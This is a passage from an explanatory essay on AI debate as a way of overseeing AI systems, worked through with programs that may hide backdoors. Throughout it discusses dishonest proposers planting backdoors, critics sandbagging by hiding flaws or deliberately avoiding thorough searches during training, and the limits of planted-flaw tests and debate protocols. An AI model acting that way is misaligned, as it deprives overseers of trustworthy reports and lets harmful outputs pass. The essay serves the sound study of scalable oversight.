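A proposer that claims to know where factors lie will therefore face questions that the critic can answer but the proposer cannot. In this test, the side that searches benefits from succeeding, so it has no reason to fail on purpose.

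The method requires that the critic can produce questions with hidden answers and that the proposer cannot distinguish them from questions that arise naturally in the debate. The researchers give a case in which the critic cannot produce such questions. Let H be a cryptographic hash function. Given x, the task is to find a w such that H(x, w) equals a fixed target, as in Bitcoin mining. The critic cannot pick w first and then work out a suitable x, because finding such an x is as hard as the original task. The critic can produce such questions if the target y is part of the question. It picks x and w at random, computes y = H(x, w) and asks for a w that gives this y. Nobody who sees only x and y can feasibly tell that the critic chose the answer first.

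Planting seems to be possible because of the freedom to choose the target, and the researchers looked for a general condition that would guarantee it. One candidate condition was that whenever a type of question can come up, its negation is equally likely to come up. The critic could then pick any checking procedure and any w. If w passed the check, the critic would ask for something that passes, and otherwise it would ask for something that fails. In both cases, it would already have w as an answer.

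However, the researchers conclude that debate between bounded systems cannot require this condition. Under it, a debater that can find a route of at most a given length through a network would also have to be able to find one longer than a given length that never visits the same point twice. The first task is easy, but the second is NP-hard.

Another problem, raised in a comment under the post, is that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know". It would notice that it does not know the new number's factors, whereas the original proposer might know its own number's factors because it chose them. The reply was that without an argument linking the difficulty of the two questions, repeated answers of "I don't know" would not be evidence that the proposer cannot reliably answer the original question. The researchers did not know how to state such a link as a useful assumption and could not make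 this version of the debate work, though they had another version with better properties.

The same objection applies to backdoors. For the program with the stored 256-bit value, the critic could write 20 similar programs, toss a coin for each to decide whether to store the generator's output or random bits, and ask a copy of the proposer which ones have triggers. A copy that can only guess will get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. A failure would show that the copy cannot check such programs. But an honest proposer can know that its own program is sound without being able to check it, because it remembers drawing the stored value at random. The test undermines a claim such as "I have examined this program and found it safe", but not "I wrote this program and put nothing in it".

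### A critic that does not try

The judge checks the witness, so a critic cannot fake finding a flaw, but it can pretend to be unable to find one. This is called sandbagging, and it is therefore the main weakness of planted-flaw tests. It includes hiding a flaw the critic has found and searching less hard than it could.

Under the ordinary rules, a critic has little reason to withhold an objection. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater with a 10% chance of winning, which gains by raising any objection that gives it a better chance. If it raises none, it probably has no good objection. But they were unsure what a judge should infer from silence, because that depends on how debaters decide when to object, which in turn depends on what the judge will infer.

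If the critic scores as much for demonstrating inability as for finding a witness, it has no reason to search. The rules could award more points for a witness, but the incentive may still be small. Suppose a witness earns one point, demonstrated inability earns half a point, one program in ten has a backdoor, and a thorough search finds half of those backdoors. The search then yields a witness 5% of the time and earns the critic an extra half point when it does, an average gain of 0.025 points. If training also rewards short answers or penalises computing time, the critic may do better by skipping the search.

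The incentives in the planted-flaw test itself are worse. Suppose the critic will take part in 1,000 later debates and can gain half a point in each if the judge believes it cannot find backdoors. It could then gain up to 500 points by missing all the planted backdoors. If it could find all 20, the tester would have to award more than 25 points for each find to make honest searching worthwhile.

A simpler remedy is to give the search to a system that is rewarded only for finding backdoors, such as a second copy of the critic with the same weights and compute budget but no stake in the debate. If the copy finds 12 of the 20 planted backdoors after the critic found none, the critic was not searching as well as it could. The copy can also search the real program.

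A copy that finds nothing is less informative. If the model avoids finding backdoors for some reason other than the score, every copy may do the same, so separately trained searchers would be a better check. A commenter on the report by Barnes and colleagues also doubted that copies of one model know the same things. The commenter imagined playing against their own copy, with each player solving a separate puzzle as fast as possible. Each would concentrate on their own puzzle and learn nothing about the other's, even if both could see both puzzles and each other's thoughts. Similarly, a proposer may have spent its effort building the program while the critic worked on something else.

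The reply was that the debaters should share internal activations as well as weights, or in practice that a single model should produce both sides' statements. Irving made a similar point in later forum comments. He thinks that the proposer should not be able to hide things from the critic if the two debaters are similar and the critic can attend to the proposer's thoughts or to everything in its context. If a critic claims that it could not have found a backdoor, but it searched without the proposer's notes and activations, a judge could provide them and ask it to search again.

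### What an exploration guarantee would add

Rewarding a model for finding backdoors teaches it to search well only if it sometimes searches well during training, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model tries and that then scores well. Suppose a model is capable of a very thorough search but attempts one in only one of every 10,000 training episodes. In a run of 1,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never attempts a thorough search and so is never rewarded for one. A model could deliberately hide this ability by avoiding thorough searches throughout training.

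An exploration guarantee would be a reason to believe that this has not happened, because training would have made the model try a wide enough range of strategies to find the good ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists such guarantees among the things debate would need in order to reward the behaviour people want, along with good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. The sketch claims that debate training can cap the proportion of a system's outputs that are misaligned, provided the system does not deliberately underperform during training.

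The argument from inability infers that a system with the critic's abilities could not have found anything, because the critic found nothing despite having every incentive to. An exploration guarantee would justify this inference, so twenty misses by such a critic would be statistical evidence of its inability. The guarantee would not show whether the planted backdoors resemble the real one.

No developer can yet rely on such a guarantee. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that nobody can currently make a strong argument for a system's alignment on this basis, but expresses the hope that better techniques will change this. The sketch also mainly covers settings where a few mistakes are acceptable and training continues while the system is in use, whereas a backdoor in a bank's login program may do its damage the first time somebody uses it.

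### Flaws planted by a cleverer proposer

A planted-flaw test measures how often the critic finds the tester's backdoors. If the proposer hides backdoors better than the tester does, the critic will probably find a smaller share of the proposer's. Irving says his expectation about similar debaters fails when the proposer is a stronger or very different model.

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, can give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and gives each player a rating for the task. One of its four main games, Backdoor Code, is about backdoors in programs. Under the standard Elo formula, a player wins half the time against an equal and about 9% of the time against an opponent rated 400 points higher. If the same formula held for backdoors, a critic that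 found half of the backdoors planted by an equal would find about 9% of those planted by a proposer rated 400 points higher.

A tester could in principle measure this curve using weaker proposers and extrapolate to stronger ones. But the study models a player's rating as flat at low general ability, rising in the middle and flat again at high ability. A tester whose measurements all came from a flat part could not tell where the rise begins.

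Because of this mismatch, tests with easy flaws can support the critic's claim of inability much better than the proposer's claim of safety. A critic that misses nearly all of a mediocre tester's backdoors would probably miss those of a cleverer proposer too. But even if the critic finds 299 out of 299, the proposer cannot conclude that the critic would have found the proposer's own backdoor.

Tests with hard flaws can mislead in the other direction. If a tester hid every trigger behind a one-way function, any critic would miss all 20, which would show only that one-way functions are hard to invert. That result would be relevant to a program that compares secret values but not to a short program that sorts a list. Averaging over different kinds of flaws can also mislead. A critic that finds all ten ordinary backdoors and none of ten cryptographic ones has a detection rate of 50%, which describes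 neither kind.

The debaters will therefore argue about which flaws to use, since the critic benefits if they are too hard and the proposer benefits if they are too easy. The judge could have copies of the proposer write new programs to the same specification, each with a backdoor, because their ways of hiding backdoors should be the closest to the proposer's own. But a dishonest proposer wants the critic to appear competent, and its copies could help by hiding their backdoors badly. The judge would have to reward the copies for backdoors that escape detection, and would again need assurance that they had tried their best.

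Comparable test cases may also be hard to produce. A tester can write 20 login programs, but perhaps not 20 drug trials or reservoir plans as detailed as the proposer's, each with a hidden defect that experts agree is real. If the tester inserts a defect into an existing plan, the critic may notice the change in style rather than the danger, which would inflate its detection rate.

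## Whether inability to find a backdoor is a reason to reject a proposal

Suppose a critic has convinced the judge that the critic would probably have missed a backdoor if the proposer's program had one. The judge still has to accept or reject the program. The right choice depends on the critic's detection rate, but also on how likely a backdoor was before the search and how much harm it would do.

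### How much risk a judge can accept

Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the search and d the critic's detection rate. In terms of probabilities rather than odds, Bayes' rule gives the risk after a failed search as

q = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose that a sound program brings its users a gain of 1 and a program with a backdoor brings them a loss of L. Accepting the program has an expected value of (1 − q) − qL and rejecting it has a value of 0, so the judge should accept if q is below 1/(1 + L). If L is 100, the limit is 1/101, or just under 1%. With p at 10%, the risk q after a failed search is about 9.5% if the detection rate is 5%, 1.1% if it is 90%, and 0.1% if it is 99%, so the judge should accept only in the last case.

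The same formula gives the detection rate that a critic must exceed before its failed search justifies acceptance:

| Probability before the search | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No search needed | No search needed | 0.1% |
| 1% | No search needed | 1% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

A failed search never makes a backdoor more likely. If the critic could not have found one, the risk after the search, q, equals the risk before it, p, and the judge should reject the program only if it would have done so without a search. With L at 100, the judge should accept a program with a 0.5% chance of a backdoor, even if the critic proves that it could not search the program. If the chance is 10%, the judge should reject the program, because the critic's proof shows that the failed search does not lower the risk to 1%. The critic's inability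 to find a backdoor is therefore a reason to reject a program only when the initial risk is already too high for the stakes.

The calculation also assumes that gains can offset losses. A judge that accepts 1,000 programs, each with a 0.1% chance of a backdoor, can expect to gain 999 and lose 100. But there is a 63% chance that at least one has a backdoor. If a single backdoor could do irreparable harm, later gains would not make up for it, and the judge should set L much higher.

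### Estimating the risk when the proposer may be an adversary

For ordinary software, a judge could estimate p from how often similar programs have contained backdoors. This doesn't work if the proposer chose the program because it is hard to inspect.

Suppose that 2% of proposers are dishonest and always submit programs that are hard to inspect, while honest proposers do so 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposers, 20 dishonest and 98 honest ones submit such programs, so the chance that any one of these programs comes from a dishonest proposer is 17%. If honest proposers always submitted such programs too, the chance would be only 2%. Difficulty of inspection is therefore evidence against a proposer only if an honest proposer could have submitted a program that does the same job and is easier to inspect. The weights of a large neural network are hard to inspect no matter who trained it, so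 this difficulty is little evidence about the trainer's motives.

A dishonest proposer can also adapt to the judge's rule by choosing a kind of program that honest proposers often submit and that critics are bad at searching. This makes past records misleading about both p and d.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on an upper limit on how often a trained system makes errors, so it doesn't need to estimate the proposer's motives. It assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences, as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. The limit can be used as p, but it is an average over all the system's outputs. If 1% of outputs are bad, and all of the bad ones are among the 5% that nobody can inspect, then an output that nobody can inspect has a 20% chance of being bad.

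### Rejecting sound proposals along with unsafe ones

The main objection to the argument from inability is that it works equally well against safe and unsafe proposals, such as the two programs where one stores a pseudorandom generator's output and the other stores random bits.

Suppose a judge receives 1,000 programs that nobody can inspect, and 100 of them contain backdoors. If L is 100, rejecting them all gives up gains of 900 and avoids losses of 10,000. The judge is right to reject them, but nine out of ten rejections discard a sound program. The verdicts are also a poor training signal, because the proposer gets the same result whether or not it planted a backdoor and so has no incentive to submit the sound version of such a program.

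Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that "we can never know anything for certain". In their holiday example, a debater might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The opponent can defeat this argument only by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks outweighs every advantage of Alaska. If the judge can't compare it with one of Alaska's advantages, the reply fails. But a proposer with a sound program that nobody can inspect may have no similar reply.

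This problem may affect a large share of useful work. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think systems that make such decisions could be supervised either by identifying a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or by finding grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion by debate.

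*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* proposes a similar restriction on questions. People would identify the largest class of questions for which they have strong reasons to think debate is safe, and allow debates only on those. They would then need to ask how powerful the restricted system is. The same question applies to a judge that rejects whatever it cannot check, since it may be very safe but approve almost nothing of value. The debate rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version of this drawback, because they reject even true claims if the only feasible arguments for them are too sensitive to small errors.

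### Showing a second plausible sample

A critic can also attack a proposal by presenting an equally plausible alternative. Irving and colleagues discuss this for simulations that include random events. A dishonest proposer can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible, even though the whole sequence is extremely unlikely.

Suppose a proposer defends a reservoir plan with a simulation of 30 years of rainfall, in which wet and dry years are equally likely. If every year in the simulation is wet, the critic can point out that the chance of this is about one in a billion. A more careful proposer might choose a sequence with no such obvious sign, and Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a sign to find. In that case, the critic can show another plausible sequence in which the reservoir runs dry. The two samples are evidence that individual samples cannot settle whether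 the plan is good.

Irving and colleagues warn that a dishonest critic might use the same method against a reasonable sample. Suppose the reservoir handles 99% of typical sequences. A critic that runs 500 simulations has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and it can present that failure without mentioning the successes. The judge sees one success and one failure, just as it might if the plan failed half the time.

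If simulations take little compute, the judge can have both debaters agree on the rules, then draw the random numbers itself and count the failures in 100 runs. This is harder when a simulation is too long to run in full. Irving and colleagues note that including the random numbers in the question would make the simulation predictable in principle, but they think real systems probably could not learn to play the resulting debate, especially if small changes have large effects. They leave open how to design a better procedure.

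With programs, the critic can write a near-copy of the proposer's program that contains a backdoor, show the judge its trigger, and challenge anyone to tell the two programs apart without the trigger. If no one can, that is good evidence that inspection cannot distinguish them. But if a sound program stores random bits, a critic could make such a copy of it too, by replacing those bits with the generator's output. The copy therefore shows that d is low but tells us nothing about p.

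### Rewarding proposals that are easy to inspect

The judge would reject fewer sound proposals if proposers were rewarded for making their work easy to check, which sometimes takes almost no effort. For example, a proposer that needs a random-looking value in its program can calculate it from a published sentence with a standard hash function, and tell the judge which sentence it used. Cryptographers call such values nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. For the program with the stored 256-bit value, a dishonest proposer would have to try around 2¹²⁸ sentences to find one that gives the program a trigger.

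In other cases, the system may become less capable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. The solutions had to be correct and convincing, and the verifier was meant to reject wrong solutions written by a "sneaky" version of the same model. The resulting model answered 60% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

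*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method was right only 22.3% of the time, although they suggest that part of the lost accuracy came from not letting the model reason before writing its proof.

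These results don't show that people can check the translated solutions, because Kim and Lee did not test them on human readers. Their training also used known answers to penalise translations that made wrong solutions convincing, and nobody has such answers for programs with undetectable backdoors. A translator that preserves a program's behaviour on every input will also preserve its backdoor, however clearly it rewrites the rest.

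Irving and colleagues suggest that the loss of ability may be acceptable. A model that learns to look for objections to its own arguments may reason better, and people may not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain. They add that waiting for strong systems trained by debate would still bring most of the benefits, if the delay is acceptable. For urgent work, the delay may be the bigger drawback.

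### Comparing proposals

A judge can also compare proposals instead of assessing each one alone. Irving and colleagues point out that if a judge can rank any two holiday destinations, a debate with two statements is enough to find the best one. If the first debater names a destination that isn't the best, the second can win by naming a better one.

In a debate about a program, the critic could offer a simpler program that does nearly the same job. Suppose the original would gain 1 but has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, while the simpler program would gain 0.8 and has a 0.1% chance. If the loss from a backdoor, L, is 100, the original is worth about −4 on average and the simpler one about 0.7. The judge should choose the simpler program, even though its possible gain is a fifth smaller.

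This makes it harder for a critic to win every debate by saying it can't tell whether the proposal is safe, because the same objection counts against its own program if that one is no easier to inspect. But if both programs have a 5% risk, the better one may still be worth −4, so doing nothing has to be one of the options. The critic also has to write a whole program, which uses computing time it could have spent searching for a backdoor. A dishonest critic's program could itself contain a backdoor, so the original proposer would need time to examine it.

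### Showing that the critic would have found a backdoor

The proposer could answer the critic by demonstrating a high detection rate. If the initial risk is 10% and L is 100, the rate has to exceed 91%. To show that with 95% confidence, a critic would need to find every one of 32 comparable planted backdoors. If L is 1,000, the critic would need to find every one of 332. At ten hours per search, this would take 320 hours when L is 100 and 3,320 hours when L is 1,000.

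Another possibility is to repeat the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* proposes that people use a research paper written by an AI system only if it passes all n debates conducted by a trained checker. If each debate independently has a 50% chance of revealing a flaw, five debates have a 97% chance. But if the checker always finds half of all flaws and never finds the rest, repeating the debate leaves its detection rate at 50%. Repetition therefore doesn't help with flaws that no feasible search would reveal.

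The proposer can also supply tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that code reviewers often struggle to find a bug by reading, but can estimate where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. No single test has to be conclusive, as long as the tests together make it likely that the program works. Tests can reduce the risk of ordinary bugs, but they do little about a secret trigger that none of them includes.

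This approach rejects some sound proposals because nobody can demonstrate a high detection rate for them, sometimes because testers cannot produce comparable cases. Proposals that qualify will take longer and cost more.

### Setting the burden of proof by the stakes

A judge can put the burden of proof on the proposer when a backdoor would do a lot of harm, and on the critic when it would not. In the calculation above, the proposer has to bring the risk below 1/(1 + L). If L is 5, the limit is about 17%, so the judge can accept a program with a 10% risk even if the critic could not have found a backdoor.

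The burden is heavy when a proposal is safe only if many separate conditions hold. *The limits of AI safety via debate* points out that in some debates one side has to establish every necessary condition, while the other has to defeat only one. If a program's safety depends on 20 independent conditions, each with a 99.9% chance of holding, there is about a 2% chance that at least one fails. If L is 100, that risk is too high, and each condition would need a slightly more than 99.95% chance of holding to make the proposal acceptable.

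Reducing the harm a backdoor could do may be easier than showing that there is none. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI system that does research for 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper, and starts again after developers reset the datacentre. The sketch treats a setting as low-stakes if the maximum harm from any one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with the total value at stake.

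Such restrictions also limit what the system can do. This system cannot act outside the datacentre, and the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. According to the sketch, the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. If people later copy a program out of the datacentre, a backdoor in it could still do damage.

### Actions and factual questions

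If the judge rejects a new program, people can usually keep using the old one. Rejection is then a safe default, because the judge can decline to install the new program even if nobody knows whether it has a backdoor.

A factual question differs from a proposal because refusing to answer it does not make either answer true. In the debate about RSA-2048, each debater can say, "Your argument contains an error, but I cannot locate it." If the judge rejected every claim that met this objection, it would reject both "this number has a smaller prime factor" and "this number has no smaller prime factor", although one of them must be true. If rejecting a claim meant accepting its opposite, the judge's answer would depend on which debater had to make a claim.

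The judge therefore needs to be able to declare a debate undecided. Irving and colleagues consider an honest admission of ignorance acceptable and a successful lie potentially disastrous. But someone who needs the answer still has to act when the debate is undecided. A doctor who asks whether a drug is dangerous to take with a heart medicine must either prescribe it or not.

Debaters can give probabilities for their claims, but Barnes and Christiano point out that simply choosing the better answer can reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while its opponent says 99.99%. The judge will prefer the overconfident debater 98% of the time, because the claim will turn out to be true that often. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by how much probability it gave to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the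 overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points over its opponent if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, so it loses on average. This scoring lets a debater express partial ignorance without conceding the whole question, but the judge must eventually be able to establish whether some of the claims are true.

### When doing nothing is risky

Keeping the old program can be unsafe. Suppose attackers are already exploiting a fault in it, and the proposer offers a patch. Let c be the harm from leaving the fault in place. The judge should accept the patch if the probability of a backdoor is below (1 + c)/(1 + L). With L at 100 and c at 10, the limit is about 11%, so the judge should install a patch with a 10% chance of a backdoor, even if the critic has shown that it could not have found one.

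If the judge could instead take the system offline at a loss of only 3, the limit would fall to about 4%, and the judge should take it offline. A dishonest proposer therefore benefits from exaggerating the urgency or waiting for an emergency, and the critic should be able to challenge the proposer's estimate of c. That may be easier than finding a backdoor, since a judge can check records of attacks.

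In the forum discussion *The "AI Debate" Debate*, one commenter argues that debate is unlikely to be safe unless its honest answers are about as capable as those of a potential malicious AI system. Otherwise, people could not use the answers to stop such a system, and would be little better off than if they tried to supervise it directly. The post's author replies that if debate is not itself dangerous, people can try it and adjust it until it is useful, and expects the leading AI projects to be at least a few months ahead of the rest. If the commenter is right, a judge that rejects too many useful proposals also increases the danger from AI systems that other people run without such checks.

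## Debate rules that do not depend on locating the flaw

When the critic cannot search proposals for flaws, the judge must either reject them all, including many sound ones, or accept them and sometimes accept a hidden flaw. Theorists have proposed three sets of debate rules that change the critic's task to avoid this choice. They differ in how much the proposer must write out and in what the critic must know.

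### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues looked for rules under which both the honest debater and the judge need little computation, and called the result doubly-efficient debate. It covers tasks that a program, or a person following written instructions, could complete in T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. The simplest version has three moves:

1. The proposer writes out all T steps.
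2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If the proposer's final answer is false, the critic can carry out the instructions itself and compare its record with the proposer's. At the first place where the two records differ, all the earlier entries are correct, so the proposer's entry does not follow from them. The judge can see this without reading the rest. Unlimited computing power would not help the proposer, because every record that ends in a false answer contains such an entry. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

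This version lets the judge read selected parts of the record and lets the debaters question separate copies of each other. In a warm-up version from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides, the proposer states only what the program's memory contains halfway through its run. The critic picks the half that contains an error, and the debaters repeat this on that half until two neighbouring states remain. A million-step program takes 20 rounds. The critic can tell which half to pick by running the program to the halfway point, but in the prime-counting debate the same choice could take it 40,000 years.

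The proposer may also have to find a solution before defending it. It then states the solution with an argument for it, and the record covers the checking of that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind a language model that drafts a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

For tasks with an exact mathematical definition, a single AI system can often convince a weak checker without any opponent. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems behind this are false when the computation depends on a black box that one can query but not look inside. They treat human judgement as a black box, so their method needs an opponent.

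### Judgements that differ from person to person

Another version of the rules allows for disagreement among people. At each step that calls for a judgement, the proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes. Suppose it is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one study's methods. If the critic objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people. The proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

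Small errors in many such probabilities can add up to a large error in the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a number K such that changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements grows as K². A task of T steps can have a K of about T, but the method reduces the number of judgements only if K is well below the square root of T. For a task of a million steps, that means well below 1,000. The constants are also large, so even with K = 1, the published rules require millions of samples when the critic objects.

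All versions require a complete argument that the debaters can feasibly write down and that people could check in full if they had the time. For the claim that a program passes 10,000 tests, the record of the 10,000 runs is such an argument. An argument that none of 2¹²⁸ possible inputs is a trigger would be too long to write down, unless somebody knows a shorter one than trying them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very capable AI systems may do computations for which no record of feasible length exists that people could check. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

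### Prover-estimator debate

The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 return to breaking a claim into sub-claims, so nobody has to write out the whole argument. The critic, which they call the estimator, no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. The debate goes as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states how probable it thinks a "yes" is.
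2. The proposer says whether the critic's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the current claim into q sub-claims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives each sub-claim a provisional truth value, which together imply a provisional verdict on the current claim. The proposer gains points if the verdict differs from the critic's earlier probability in the direction the proposer predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
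5. The proposer picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. After d rounds, the judge decides the last sub-claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Whatever the proposer gains, the critic loses. The number of points at stake grows each round.

Suppose the proposer defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The critic says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It therefore assigns each sub-claim a 90% probability of being true, but assigns zero probability to all ten being true. This lets the critic maintain that the main claim is false without naming a false sub-claim.

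If the proposer picks one of the ten and splits it in the same way, the critic can give each new sub-claim a probability of 99%. After five rounds, the probability is 99.999%. The judge will find the last sub-claim true in all but one of 100,000 such debates, so the proposer would win nearly all of them under the 2018 rules. Under the new rules, a proposer that says the critic's estimate is too low gains 0.00001 points when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.99999 when it is false, so its average gain is zero.

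### Estimates that the proposer cannot tell from the truth

In this example, the critic can work out good probabilities from the structure of the argument. The general proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that no test from a given set can tell two sources of answers apart. Here the sources are the true answers to the sub-claims and random answers drawn from the critic's probabilities. The critic's probabilities are good enough if, for every test f that the proposer could compute,

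| average of f on the true answers − average of f on the drawn answers | < δ,

where δ is a small number and the averages run over many questions.

For example, suppose the critic gives each of 1,000 sub-claims a 90% probability, and 900 of them are true. If the proposer can pick out 200 of which only 120 are true, it has a successful test, because about 180 of them would be true if the answers were drawn from the critic's probabilities. The critic should then lower its estimates for those 200. The proof starts with a critic that considers all combinations of answers equally likely and corrects it each time a test succeeds. A theorem about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to roughly 2^q/δ². Each correction uses the proposer's abilities, so the final critic needs only a limited multiple of the proposer's computation.

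That multiple can still be enormous, because the bound on the critic's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and over a billion for ten, so the proposer must use only a few at a time. Nobody can carry out the procedure in the proof, because each correction requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a suitable critic exists, but training has to find one.

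### Stable arguments

Under these rules, a dishonest critic could also try to defeat an honest proposer. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true sub-claims. The critic says the main claim is false because exactly one sub-claim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The critic is completely wrong about the main claim, but whichever sub-claim the proposer picks, the proposer can show only that the critic's probability estimate is off by one percentage point.

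Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest proposer's argument to be stable. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error about each sub-claim is at most ε, the probability of error about the conclusion is at most ρε. For 100 sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so losses in later rounds outweigh earlier gains. A critic whose opening estimate is off by ε gains at most ε/ρ^(d+1) at the start but loses at least ε/ρ^d over the rest of the debate.

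Only the honest proposer needs a stable argument. A dishonest proposer gains nothing from an unstable one, because the critic can still produce probabilities that the proposer cannot distinguish from the truth.

The definition of a stable argument changed in July 2026, after three researchers who later joined the paper found an error in its main theorem. The original definition concerned the probability of each sub-claim given the truth of others, and the corrected one concerns the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe the earlier version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. They report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the basic claims. Their result uses repeated majority votes, a method that goes back to John von Neumann. They don't know how often such evidence exists, or whether a judge given three pieces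 of evidence could tell if they were independent.

In the comments on that post, Barnes praises the mathematics but says it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The rules exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. She does not think the rules solve the examples in her original post, and Irving agrees with her overall assessment. Barnes wants a way to recognise the honest arguments among those that might be obfuscated, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring them all.

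Jacob Pfau, another commenter, suggests testing how often stable arguments exist by debating questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

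### A guarantee on average

An honest proposer that knows the answer to every sub-claim and has a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points against any critic. Against a suitable critic, a proposer that is right on a fraction a of questions can expect at most a/ρ^(d+1) points plus a small allowance, η. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest proposer can expect at least 1/4,096 of a point, and one that is right on 90% of questions can expect at most nine tenths of that, plus η.

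Training can detect a difference this small only if η is even smaller, and the bound on the critic's size grows as 1/η². To ensure that the proposer is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, the theorem sets η at about 0.0000024, which makes 1/η² about 170 billion. The bound is an upper limit on the size the critic needs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large it has to be.

The guarantee holds only on average because indistinguishability also holds only on average. The critic may be badly wrong on a particular question, provided that the proposer can't recognise such questions in advance. A judge who watches a single debate therefore cannot be sure which side is right. This is a serious limitation for backdoors, because if one program in 10,000 controls something valuable, a proposer could lie about that program, be honest about all the others, and still have an excellent average.

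The proof also establishes only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the proposer commits first, and the proof constructs the critic by repeatedly running that proposer. If the proposer changes its strategy, the same critic may no longer be able to compete with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer.

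The rules also assume that the critic can use whatever the proposer knows. In the example with ten sub-claims per round, suppose the proposer planted the flaw and can always pick a true sub-claim. After five rounds it gains 0.00001 points with no risk of a loss. An honest proposer in a debate with ρ = 10 and d = 5 can count on only 0.000001 points, so lying would gain ten times as many. When a commenter asked what happens if the proposer knows where the flaw is and the critic does not, Irving replied that both debaters have the same abilities in the paper. A critic that could run the proposer many times would notice which sub-claim it always avoids.

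### A first training experiment

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The proposer and the critic started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and stronger commercial models acted as the judge. The critic learned from the judge's verdicts on sub-claims after every batch of debates, and the proposer learned by reinforcement every fifth batch.

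Neither model clearly improved. The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In one transcript, the proposer's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the critic gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

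Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory do not automatically produce good behaviour under standard training. They say the failure is not only a matter of scale, but they also list the small models and short debates among the likely causes, and they did not test larger models or longer debates. The debates contained no deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment shows that the rules can be hard to train with, but the models never argued well enough to test whether the rules work against obfuscated arguments.

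### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed rules that handle the same class of problems with simpler moves:

1. The proposer breaks the claim into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. Under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, these answers must support its main answer.
2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once.
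3. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.
4. After d levels, the judge decides the last sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

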